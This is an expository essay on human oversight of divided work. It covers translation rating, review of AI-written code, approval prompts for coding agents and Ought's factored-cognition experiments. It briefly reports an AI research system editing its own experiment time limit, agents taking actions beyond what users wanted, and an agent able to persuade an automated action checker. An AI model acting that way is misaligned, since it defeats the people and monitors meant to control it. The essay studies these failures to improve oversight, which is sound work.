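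Other errors lie within one sentence, but a rater needs the rest of the text to recognise them. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a system has to guess whether to write "he resigned" or "she resigned". If it guesses wrong, the sentence is still good English and a possible reading of the Chinese. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) makes a similar distinction between some mistranslations, which raters miss because they don't know what an isolated sentence was meant to say, and problems with how sentences connect, which they can't see at all.

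This matters for any scheme that gives people small pieces of AI work to check. A note saying the article is about a woman would let a checker catch the wrong pronoun, but somebody has to compare the pieces to catch the changing name.

Like the sentence raters, the Microsoft system worked on one sentence at a time, so it had no record of what it had called the app before. Modern language models can translate a whole article at once, which should make this kind of error rarer. As of 2025, some still couldn't do so reliably. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes feeding paragraphs one at a time to models that failed on whole documents.

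### How much of the document raters need

Other researchers reached a similar view of the Microsoft result. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) identified three possible problems with it: the raters' lack of context, their competence in translation, and the texts' original language. WMT began showing raters some context in 2019, but *Reassessing Claims* still listed limited context as a weakness of that year's evaluation. In that paper's own test, raters saw the source sentences just before and after the one they were judging, and had the whole source document in a separate file.

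Raters who see only the neighbouring sentences can catch some errors, such as a wrong pronoun for a woman named in the previous sentence. They can catch a change in an app's name only if two mentions are close together. Having the whole document in a separate file lets them catch both errors, but only if they open it. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) reports that a 2020 study by Sheila Castilho and colleagues recommended showing the whole document while people judge each part of a short text, such as a news article.

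WMT now does roughly this. In its 2025 evaluation, raters for most languages saw several segments of a document at once, usually a paragraph each. They highlighted each error, marked it as minor or major, and scored the segment from 0 to 100. They could also play the video for speech and see a screenshot for social media posts.

The machine translations that raters were judging had improved greatly since 2018. Kocmi and colleagues report that human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them, while the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was in the top group for 14 of 16. When a machine may be better than a professional translator, it matters a great deal whether raters notice all its errors.

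### Raters who had the document and didn't report its faults

Showing raters the whole document doesn't guarantee that they will catch these errors. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested ten professional translators with deliberately inconsistent documents. Nine systems and a human had translated English texts into Korean, and the researchers mixed segments from these translations so that formality, terminology and the form of names could change from one segment to the next. The ten translators rated the mixed documents, ordinary documents and isolated segments on a WMT-style form, without knowing which kind of document they had.

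The mixed documents did no worse than the ordinary ones, scoring 86.9 on average compared with 86.1, and raters marked almost the same number of errors in both. They also didn't mark more errors near the joins, where the style changed.

In a separate test, three raters saw a mixed passage next to a single translator's version of the same passage. When asked which one read like the work of one consistent translator, they chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

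Kim and colleagues conclude that people can perceive the inconsistency, but that the form gives them nowhere to record it. That seems a little too strong, since a rater could have highlighted a name that changed. The separate test also made the inconsistency easier to spot by showing a consistent version alongside and telling people what to look for. Raters working through one document may not have noticed the changes, or may not have thought that consistency was part of their job. Content moderation researchers similarly had workers who ignored a discussion until a question made them read it.

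The difference in the question may also explain why context helped the raters in Läubli and colleagues' 2018 study. They compared two versions of an article and gave one verdict on the whole, while the Korean raters saw the whole document but judged each segment. If this explanation is right, people who check an AI's work in parts also need to be asked about the whole.

This experiment covered one language pair and one kind of fault. The mixed documents contained no wrong pronouns beyond those the systems had produced, so raters who see the whole document may still be better at catching pronoun errors. Scores for isolated segments explained 52% of the variation in scores for mixed documents but only 20% for ordinary ones, which suggests that raters drew on the surrounding text when it was coherent.

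### The cost of showing more

Evaluators originally preferred to rate single sentences partly because each verdict took less reading. If a rater gives one verdict per article and articles average eight sentences, collecting the same number of verdicts takes eight times as much reading. WMT avoids most of that extra reading by asking raters to score every segment while the document is in view.

This can even save time. Kim and colleagues' raters spent less time on each segment when they had the document:

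| Per segment | Isolated | In a document | In a mixed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 76 seconds | 61 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Errors marked | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors marked | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Segments with no errors marked | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) also found that raters spent less time per segment in longer documents, probably because they switched subjects less often.

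Raters who had the document also marked 13% fewer major errors, which may be a drawback of working faster. They could have been skimming and missing errors inside the segment, or the document could have correctly shown them that an apparent serious mistake was fine, as earlier tweets did for swearing between friends. Results from the mixed documents slightly suggest skimming, because raters went through these fastest and marked the fewest major errors in them, although they had extra faults. But the differences are small, and nobody had planted known errors in the texts, so the figures can't show how many errors raters missed.

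*Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (2020) found that raters agreed less with one another when they had to judge longer segments all at once, and suggested that mental load was the reason. Lower agreement means that at least some raters are missing errors or marking things that aren't errors, but it doesn't show which of these mistakes they are making.

WMT's organisers also worried about fatigue. For two language pairs in 2025, raters used a more detailed method that also records the type of each error. The organisers kept the tasks short by cutting documents to at most 12 source sentences. They divided stories into chunks of that length and treated each chunk as a separate document. The English story in that year's test had 873 sentences in two chapters. If a character's name changed between chunks, a rater could not see the change from either chunk alone.

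Another way to add context is to show several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with English-to-Japanese translations. The researchers expected comparison to help people find errors, because a mistake in one version draws attention to similar mistakes in the others. With three versions on the screen instead of one, raters took 54 seconds per segment, down from 78, and the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20 points to 17. But they also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, and gave every system a higher average score. They may have stopped objecting to harmless differences in wording, or looked less closely at each version.

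The instructions seem to matter as well as the display. In a smaller test, Zouhar and colleagues showed one translation at a time but gave raters clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and descriptions of what the scores meant. Raters marked 3.5 errors per segment, up from 2.8.

Several of these researchers help to run WMT, and WMT (2026) announced plans for side-by-side evaluation with document context that year. The November conference programme, in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists the findings under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", so the organisers seem to have gone ahead. Seeing a second version could help a rater notice that a translation uses three names for one app. In the form that Zouhar and colleagues tested, however, raters still score one segment at a time and are not asked whether the document is consistent.

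## Reviewing code that AI wrote, split up or commented on

A line of code can be wrong because of a line in another file, just as a translated sentence can be wrong because of another sentence in the article. Software teams have long looked for such errors through code review, in which colleagues check a developer's work before it becomes part of the program.

A developer submits a change, which may add, remove or rewrite lines in several files. A review tool displays those lines, usually with a few unchanged lines around them, and colleagues comment beside them. The developer fixes the problems they raise or explains why they aren't problems, and the change goes into the program once the reviewers approve it. Reviewers therefore start with only a small part of the program, and although they can normally open the rest, they have to decide what to look for.

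AI now writes much of the code that developers review. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic sells coding tools and probably uses AI more than most companies do, but coding agents have spread quickly elsewhere too. These agents write code and run commands on a developer's behalf. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used agents and a smaller one from April 2026 in which 59% did.

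### Understanding the change

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied reviewers at Microsoft before coding agents existed. They watched and interviewed 17 employees, classified 570 review comments and surveyed 873 programmers. The programmers' most common main reason for reviewing code was to find defects, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, and twice as many suggested ways to make the code tidier or easier to read. Most of the comments about defects pointed out small logic errors, and only six raised a high-level problem.

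Bacchelli and Bird think reviewers find so few serious defects because they don't understand the changes well enough. Interviewees said understanding a change was their main difficulty, and that they often didn't know why the author had made it. In the survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review. One explained that reviewing even a small change can require reading a lot of other code. In addition, 82% said people who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. The survey measured opinions, not catch rates, but the respondents reviewed code every week.

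A simple example shows why they might need to read so much. Suppose a change to an online shop's program adds this line:

`total = item_price(order) + delivery_fee(order)`

The line adds the cost of delivery to the price of the item, as it should. But `item_price` returns cents and `delivery_fee` returns dollars, and the two functions are in separate files that the review tool doesn't display. For a $25 shirt with $5 delivery, the program adds 2,500 and 5 and charges the customer $25.05. A reviewer could study the new line carefully and still not find the error. Testing the program might not reveal it either, because the total is correct when delivery is free.

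Missing context can also make reviewers object to good code. In one of the experiments below, a reviewer complained that only one part of the program used a certain function and asked the author to fix this. Other parts used it too, but the reviewer hadn't looked at them.

### Splitting a change in two

Developers often complain about changes that do several unrelated things at once, and many teams ask developers to split them up. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested whether this helps. They had 12 professional developers and 16 students review about 100 lines of changes to a small arcade game. The changes gave one of the player's enemies new behaviour and reorganised some code that all the enemies shared. Half the participants received everything as one change, and the other half received it as two, one for each purpose.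 The researchers had planted three defects, so each group of 14 could have found up to 42, counting each reviewer's finds separately.

| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Improvements suggested | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Reviewers found slightly fewer defects when the change was split, but the difference could easily be chance, and with so few people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The fall in false alarms is probably real, although it is based on only seven false alarms in total. The difference in suggested improvements could be chance.

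Screen recordings showed that reviewers who were given the changes separately opened more of the surrounding code. Di Biase and colleagues think this is the main reason these reviewers raised fewer false alarms. It may be part of the reason, but the study's figures give it only limited support, because three of the six false alarms about the combined change came from reviewers who had already looked at related code.

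The researchers had divided the work by purpose, so each piece made sense alone, and the same person reviewed both pieces with the whole game available. This may explain why people who received smaller pieces looked at more context. Splitting work this way removes much less context than showing a translator single sentences in random order. If a team gave the two changes to different reviewers, both could miss an error that arises only when the changes are combined. For example, one change might switch `delivery_fee` from cents to dollars, and the other might add the fee to a price in cents. Each could look correct to its reviewer. Di Biase and colleagues don't report testing for defects of this kind.

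### Starting from an AI's review

People can also start a code review from an AI's comments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this with 29 experienced developers, who wrote 72 reviews of short programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems across the programs, ranging from misleading documentation to faulty logic. Some reviews started from scratch and some from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). A third of the reviews started from comments that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written these and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told participants that the comments were generated automatically.

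| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | All problems reported (average) | Total time (average) | Confidence out of 5 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7.7 | 42 minutes | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 | 56 minutes | 3.7 |
| Complete review | 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments kept 89% of the problems it raised and reported more problems overall. But the extra problems were mostly minor, and these reviewers found no more of the planted problems, which independent developers rated as more serious. They didn't save time either, and the differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

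The AI's comments also affected where people looked. Reviewers who worked without an AI review commented on different parts of a program from one another, while those who started from one mostly stayed with the lines it mentioned. On one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight problems in places where only one of them commented, compared with three such problems among three reviewers who had ChatGPT's comments. A team that assigns two people to each change would therefore gain less from the second person if both started from the same AI review.

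A rough calculation suggests how many more problems people may have missed because of this narrowing. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. People working alone found half of all the problems, and if they had also found half of those ChatGPT missed, the total would have been about 71%. Instead it was about 50%, which suggests that people caught only around one in seven of the problems ChatGPT had missed. The calculation mixes a median with an average, and the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too, so the true effect could be smaller.

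These reviewers had the whole program, could run it, and had tests for its basic functions, but they didn't use this context. Giving them more probably wouldn't have helped. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before seeing the AI's comments. That would take longer, but the Chinese cytopathologists found the most disease when they worked in that order.

Current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and would presumably find more of the planted problems. When the comments covered everything, reviewers kept almost all of them and did very well. But nobody planted wrong comments in the complete review, so the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers would have noticed any.

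### Checks that could not reveal the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people reviewing code they had asked an agent to write, whereas participants in the experiments on split changes and AI comments reviewed code that somebody else had supposedly written. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic check and a message explained the problem. In the other two, the code passed the check but had a "silent" defect. The instructions warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

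One task was to calculate a customer's balance from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds. Running the provided example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. But a participant who entered an approved charge and an equal refund would get a nonzero balance when the correct answer was zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, a catch rate of 39%. The researchers traced what happened in each task:

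| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Fixed the defect | 28 |
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning an example | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem, but not the right one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Most people who missed a defect had therefore done some checking, but in 34 of the 43 failures they never produced the evidence that would have exposed it. In 79% of the failures, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people had fixed the defect, and it hardly changed after they learned how they had done on the first three tasks.

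Participants' catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They had the full code and requirements throughout, so access to context can't explain the improvement. They may have improved with practice or started to expect errors. Two thirds of the agent's programs were defective, probably a far higher share than developers see at work, so catch rates there could be lower than 39%.

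Caution also seems to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had produced one correct program in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the difference might not hold up in a larger study.

### Code that the reviewer never wrote

A reviewer who can't open the file containing `delivery_fee` lacks context that access to the file would provide. A developer whose agent wrote the whole shop can open every file, but they never had to decide whether fees should be in cents or dollars, so they may not think to check. Someone who had written both functions would at least have had to think about the units.

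Bainbridge's plant operators came to understand the process by running it, and programmers probably also come to understand a program partly by writing it. One participant in the *Looks Fine to Me* study knew what the code was supposed to produce but didn't fully understand how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. Another said it would have taken too long to work through the problem independently.

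Programming skill seemed to help people oversee the agent. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Using agents may also weaken understanding. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students using coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well.

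None of this proves that people miss more defects because they didn't write the code. To test that, researchers would need to give the same defective program to people who had written most of it and to people whose AI agent had, with the same time for review. The people who wrote the code might not always find more defects, because programmers can overlook their own mistakes, which is one reason colleagues review code. Someone who wrote a line of code assuming that every amount was in cents would probably assume it again when checking.

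The loss may matter more for a team than for a single review. The Microsoft programmers thought the best reviews came from people who already knew the files, and many of those people had presumably learned them by working on them. If agents write nearly everything, fewer people will have that knowledge. People can also learn a program by reviewing it, which Microsoft staff gave as one of their reasons for doing reviews, but they have to read closely to learn from it. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that teams merged changes co-written by AI faster, and with fewer recorded comments, than changes written only by people. The co-written changes might have been simpler or better, or people might have looked at them less carefully.

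A human author can explain the reasons for a change. Many of the Microsoft reviewers talked to the author in person, in 20–40% of cases. An agent can also explain itself, but its explanation may be persuasive and wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that checks an agent's actions before they go ahead. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations and the results of its actions from the program's input, partly so that the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision. Including them made the program worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. This shows that some context can make a checker worse, although the evidence is about an AI checker and not a person.

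### Approving one action at a time

Besides writing code, an agent also runs commands, reads files and installs software, and it may ask permission first. When it asks, the user has to judge one small step of a long task. This divides the work within a case much more finely than splitting a code change in two.

A permission prompt typically displays the command that the agent wants to run. It may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever instructions the file `setup.py` happens to contain. The paper examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without being asked, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given enough information. (Some reports involved both.)

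A command with a clear effect can still be wrong because of something outside the prompt. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job" on a group of shared computers. The agent searched for the job, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The delete command would look like what the user had asked for unless they checked whose job it was.

The user does know what they asked the agent to do. If an agent that is supposed to correct a spelling mistake tries to delete a database, the user can refuse without inspecting the database. So the approval prompt can help people catch actions that clearly don't fit the task, as long as they read it.

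Users of AI coding agents seem to approve most of the actions they are asked to review. Anthropic originally reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users miss errors, because if 97 of every 100 actions are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

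Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. At some point it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the difference, but people who click through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50.

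Missing context probably doesn't explain most of these misses, because the danger was visible in the prompt. But the testers were working on somebody else's project, where a mistake wouldn't harm them. They might have paid more attention to their own files.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which its own program blocks some actions and allows the rest. The program stopped 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands. The testers had refused just six of the 116 it allowed, so having them check everything the program approved would have raised the total only to 943.

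People might do better on the kind of action that the program tends to get wrong. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had wanted, the program let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Users know what they agreed to, but the testers in the experiment had less reason to care about that. Anthropic said that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

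In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers who use agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Those who knew about security incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Perhaps people who use agents heavily hear about more incidents and also get tired of answering more prompts, but the survey doesn't show whether this is the reason.

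Users can also write rules in advance about what an agent may do. They then decide once instead of hundreds of times, but they have to anticipate what the agent will try. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) compared such rules with asking a person about each action and with automatic review. In the study, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and the rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than either other method. People had explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions while the agent was running.

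### Reviewing the plan or the finished work

A user can review an agent's plan before the agent starts work, instead of approving each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. A plan shows the purpose of the steps and how they fit together, so users can more easily see that the agent has misunderstood the request. But the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people catch more errors in plans. Plans may be wrong more often, and users may reject a good plan because they prefer another approach.

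A plan also doesn't cover what the agent will do when something unexpected happens. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an example from the AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. The researchers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who had approved a plan to run the experiments wouldn't have known about this, and someone who saw only the results might not have either.

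Other teams review the code only after the agent has finished. Anthropic reports that the self-driving car company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review the completed changes in the morning. Reviewers can then see all the code together, including both sides of a mismatch like the one between cents and dollars. But they haven't followed the work and may have a lot to read. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way instead of only at the end. Checking along the way might help people follow what the agent is doing, but the participants' preference isn't evidence that they would catch more errors.

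Some harm never appears in the finished code. An agent can read a password, send a file to the wrong place or delete data, and then submit a change with nothing wrong in it. Reviewers would need a record of the agent's actions to discover the harm, and by then it could be too late to undo it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, over half of the responses were requests for agents with firm limits, visible actions or actions that people can reverse. Reversibility matters most for anyone who plans to review only the finished work, because they can't restore data deleted the day before without a backup.

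## Ought's experiment: judging an argument one step at a time

A developer who approves an agent's commands one at a time at least knows the whole task. Ought, a non-profit research group, studied whether people could solve hard problems together when none of them had that overview. Its approach, which it called factored cognition, splits a complex task into many small, "mostly context-free" pieces of work, done by people who each see little of the whole (Ought, 2018).

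Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Imagine you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You could look up facts and do calculations, but you couldn't learn enough about an unfamiliar field of physics to answer a hard question about it. Now suppose you can give tasks to 100 copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you get their answers immediately. If each copy can call on 100 more on the same terms, you have 10,100 helpers, and the 10,000 at the bottom may not know the original question.

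The idea matters for AI safety because, if people with little context can jointly judge a complex argument, they might also be able to supervise AI systems whose full work none of them could follow. Factored cognition is also a central part of iterated amplification, a method Paul Christiano proposed for training AI. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says it is still an open question which tasks people can usefully divide. The translation experiments give one reason for doubt, since a rater who sees only one sentence can't notice that an app's name has changed from the previous sentence.

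### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

In autumn 2018, in one of its first experiments, Ought had people write programs in relay. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteers worked on 40 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a code editor, then handed both to someone new.

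The players solved 4 of the 40 problems. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the relay teams spent an average of about 70 minutes on each, based on the 281 turns that Ought counted. But this time was spread very unevenly, with 15 problems getting fewer than five turns. Nobody timed people working alone on the same problems, so the experiment can't show how much slower the relay was.

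The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made good progress, but one line of the code was wrong, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Everyone in the chain could see all the code and notes but had too little time to understand them.

In a comment on the write-up, a former player recalled sometimes opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to turn into a self-contained task, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. Small tasks may therefore suit people adding to a piece of work better than people looking for mistakes in it, though one player's memories and one difficult bug are weak evidence.

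### From answering questions to judging answers

In late 2018, Ought also had groups of seven to ten people answer reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, by splitting each question into sub-questions. People usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5–10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours. Ought decided that the time limit was making people frantic, and that it would be better to limit how much they could read and write instead.

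The following year, Ought moved from dividing up the work to dividing up the evaluation of finished answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and if experts or AI systems can already give good answers, there is little point in rebuilding them from small pieces.

In the experiments that followed, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, much less than the full review. Two people who had read all of it offered answers, one honest and one designed to mislead. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions, and each went to another judge, who also had to choose between an honest answer and a misleading one. The trees of questions grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two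 months without reaching a final answer. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably.

### The film-review experiment

Ought then tried a simpler experiment in which people wrote short arguments in advance and judges only had to evaluate them. Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues reported the results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020).

An Ought employee read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The employee had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. One claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, in the form of a tree, with the claim at the top, a few subclaims supporting it, and quotes from the review supporting each subclaim. Someone else who had read the review rebutted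 the weak points, using only quotes.

Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps. Some saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The rebuttals they saw totaled at most 200 characters, while a whole review might have 5,000.

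At least four people judged each step. Saunders and colleagues combined the judges' estimates into a single figure and passed the step if the figure was above a threshold. They accepted the main claim only if every step passed. This rule for recomposition, which means combining the results for the steps into a verdict on the claim, makes sense if a false claim always needs at least one bad step to support it.

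The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The full trees had about four steps each. Judges made 2,722 judgments, including those on two simpler versions of each tree. One version showed only the main claim, and the other added quotes for and against it but no subclaims.

Judges who saw only the claim couldn't tell which claims were true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. Any success with the full trees therefore had to come from the arguments.

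| What the argument contained | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 26 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotes | 24 of 26 | 16 of 25 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The top two rows include two extra trees. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that Ought accepted based on the judges' estimates, and accuracy is the share of all claims it classified correctly. Ought cared most about precision because, in a system meant to supervise AI, accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one.

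With the full trees, the method caught 24 of the 25 false claims. But it rejected more than half of the true ones, which is acceptable only if redoing rejected work takes little effort.

### How much depended on the settings

Saunders and colleagues chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data, separately for each row, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. This makes the results look better than they would on new claims. In the top row, for example, judges who had nothing to base their judgments on reached an accuracy of 0.55 and perfect precision, because the chosen settings accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

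The two settings were the threshold and the percentile. The percentile determined whose estimate counted when judges disagreed. The 50th percentile is the middle estimate, and the 1st is close to the lowest.

Suppose five judges put the probability that a step holds at 20%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The 1st percentile is about 22%, so the step narrowly fails if the threshold is 23%. The 25th percentile is 60%, which passes a threshold of 50%. The median is 70%, which fails a threshold of 75%. The same five opinions can therefore lead to a claim being accepted or rejected, depending on the percentile and threshold used. The table shows how the full trees did under these three settings. The counts in the lower two rows are calculated from the published precision and recall.

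| Percentile | Threshold | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 0.69 |
| 25th | 50% | 17 of 25 | 12 of 24 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 21 of 25 | 18 of 24 | 0.55 |

Tossing a coin for each claim would give an accuracy of 0.59 or higher more than one time in ten. Under the bottom setting, Ought used judges' estimates to reject 84% of the false claims but also 75% of the true ones, so the verdict was very weak evidence of whether a claim was true.

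In the best setting, one very low estimate among the about 32 judgments on a full tree was usually enough to reject the claim. On average, judges thought most steps were more likely than not to hold, even when the person who had read the review thought the claim was false. A low estimate was therefore more informative than a high one, which is partly why this setting worked best.

A rule that requires every step to pass is also more likely to reject a sound argument the longer it is. If mistakes on different steps are unrelated, accepting 42% of true claims with about four steps each means roughly 81% of their steps passed. At that rate, a sound argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time. This estimate is crude, because some of the rejected steps were badly argued, and a more lenient setting would accept more. But Saunders and colleagues hoped eventually to judge claims about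 whole collections of books, which would take far more than four steps.

Ought's researchers had expected that combining several people's judgments would correct occasional mistakes, but found that people disagreed widely about the same step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current proposals for supervising AI piece by piece assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. Dividing the work can still help if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but many of the pieces in Ought's experiment don't seem to have been easy to judge.

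### The "high-school activists"

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". Two quotes from Ebert's review supported it: the activists "are rich kids angry at their parents", and the film is "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotes could reasonably picture teenagers. But Ebert was describing immature people in their twenties, and other details in the review make this clear, including that one of them is a college graduate.

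Both quotes were genuine, and the judge could have read them perfectly well. The error was in what they left out. Saunders and colleagues express the problem as a pair of inequalities, where *S* is the false claim, *q* is the quote and *t* is the full text of the review:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

Someone who has read only the quote should think the claim is more than 60% likely, while someone who has also read the review should put it below 10%. The first person is reasoning correctly from the evidence they have.

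The rebuttal quote was supposed to close this gap, but that is hard to do in 200 characters. Lowering a probability from 60% to 10% means lowering the odds from 1.5 to about 0.11. To justify that, the rest of the review must be at least 13.5 times as likely to have been written as it was if the claim is false as if it is true. Suppose the review contains four separate clues to the characters' ages, each twice as likely to appear if the characters are adults. Together, the clues divide the odds by 16, which lowers the probability from 60% to about 9%. A rebuttal with room for only one clue lowers it to 43%.

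Sometimes a slightly higher limit of 300 characters would have solved the problem. In other cases the relevant details were scattered across the review, so no single short quote could refute the claim, even though anyone who read the whole review would have known it was wrong.

Scattered evidence also led judges to doubt true claims. One review described unpleasant things that happen to a film's main character, including a stranger spoiling the plot of the book she is reading. The paragraph as a whole gives a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence in it is much evidence of whether the film is good. Ought rejected 12 true claims at the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. For six of them, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect to fit easily into a small tree. Mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

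### Evidence that wasn't there

Saunders and colleagues also examined the false claims that went undetected at that setting. They list nine, although their results table implies eight. In eight of the nine listed, judges had overlooked that some part of a claim had no supporting evidence.

For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together these sound convincing, but none of them shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

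A rebuttal couldn't point this out, because it had to be a quote and reviewers don't usually write about what they are not glad about. Judges had to notice the gap themselves while also weighing four subclaims and the exact wording of the claim. Saunders and colleagues thought overly complex steps had contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances, and seven of those also involved overlooked gaps.

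The judges in the activists example lacked information they needed, but a careful judge in the China example could have found the gap from the step alone, which complicates the case against narrow tasks. Only three of the nine false acceptances involved ambiguous or figurative evidence like the "brats", so missing context may not have been the main cause. Still, someone who had read the review in the China example would have known what the reviewer was excited about and might have rejected the claim without noticing any flaw in the logic.

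Three of the nine may not have been mistakes, since Saunders and colleagues concluded that the main claim in each wasn't necessarily false. The answer counted as correct for each claim was the opinion of the employee who wrote it, and nobody else checked those opinions before the experiment.

### The proposed repairs

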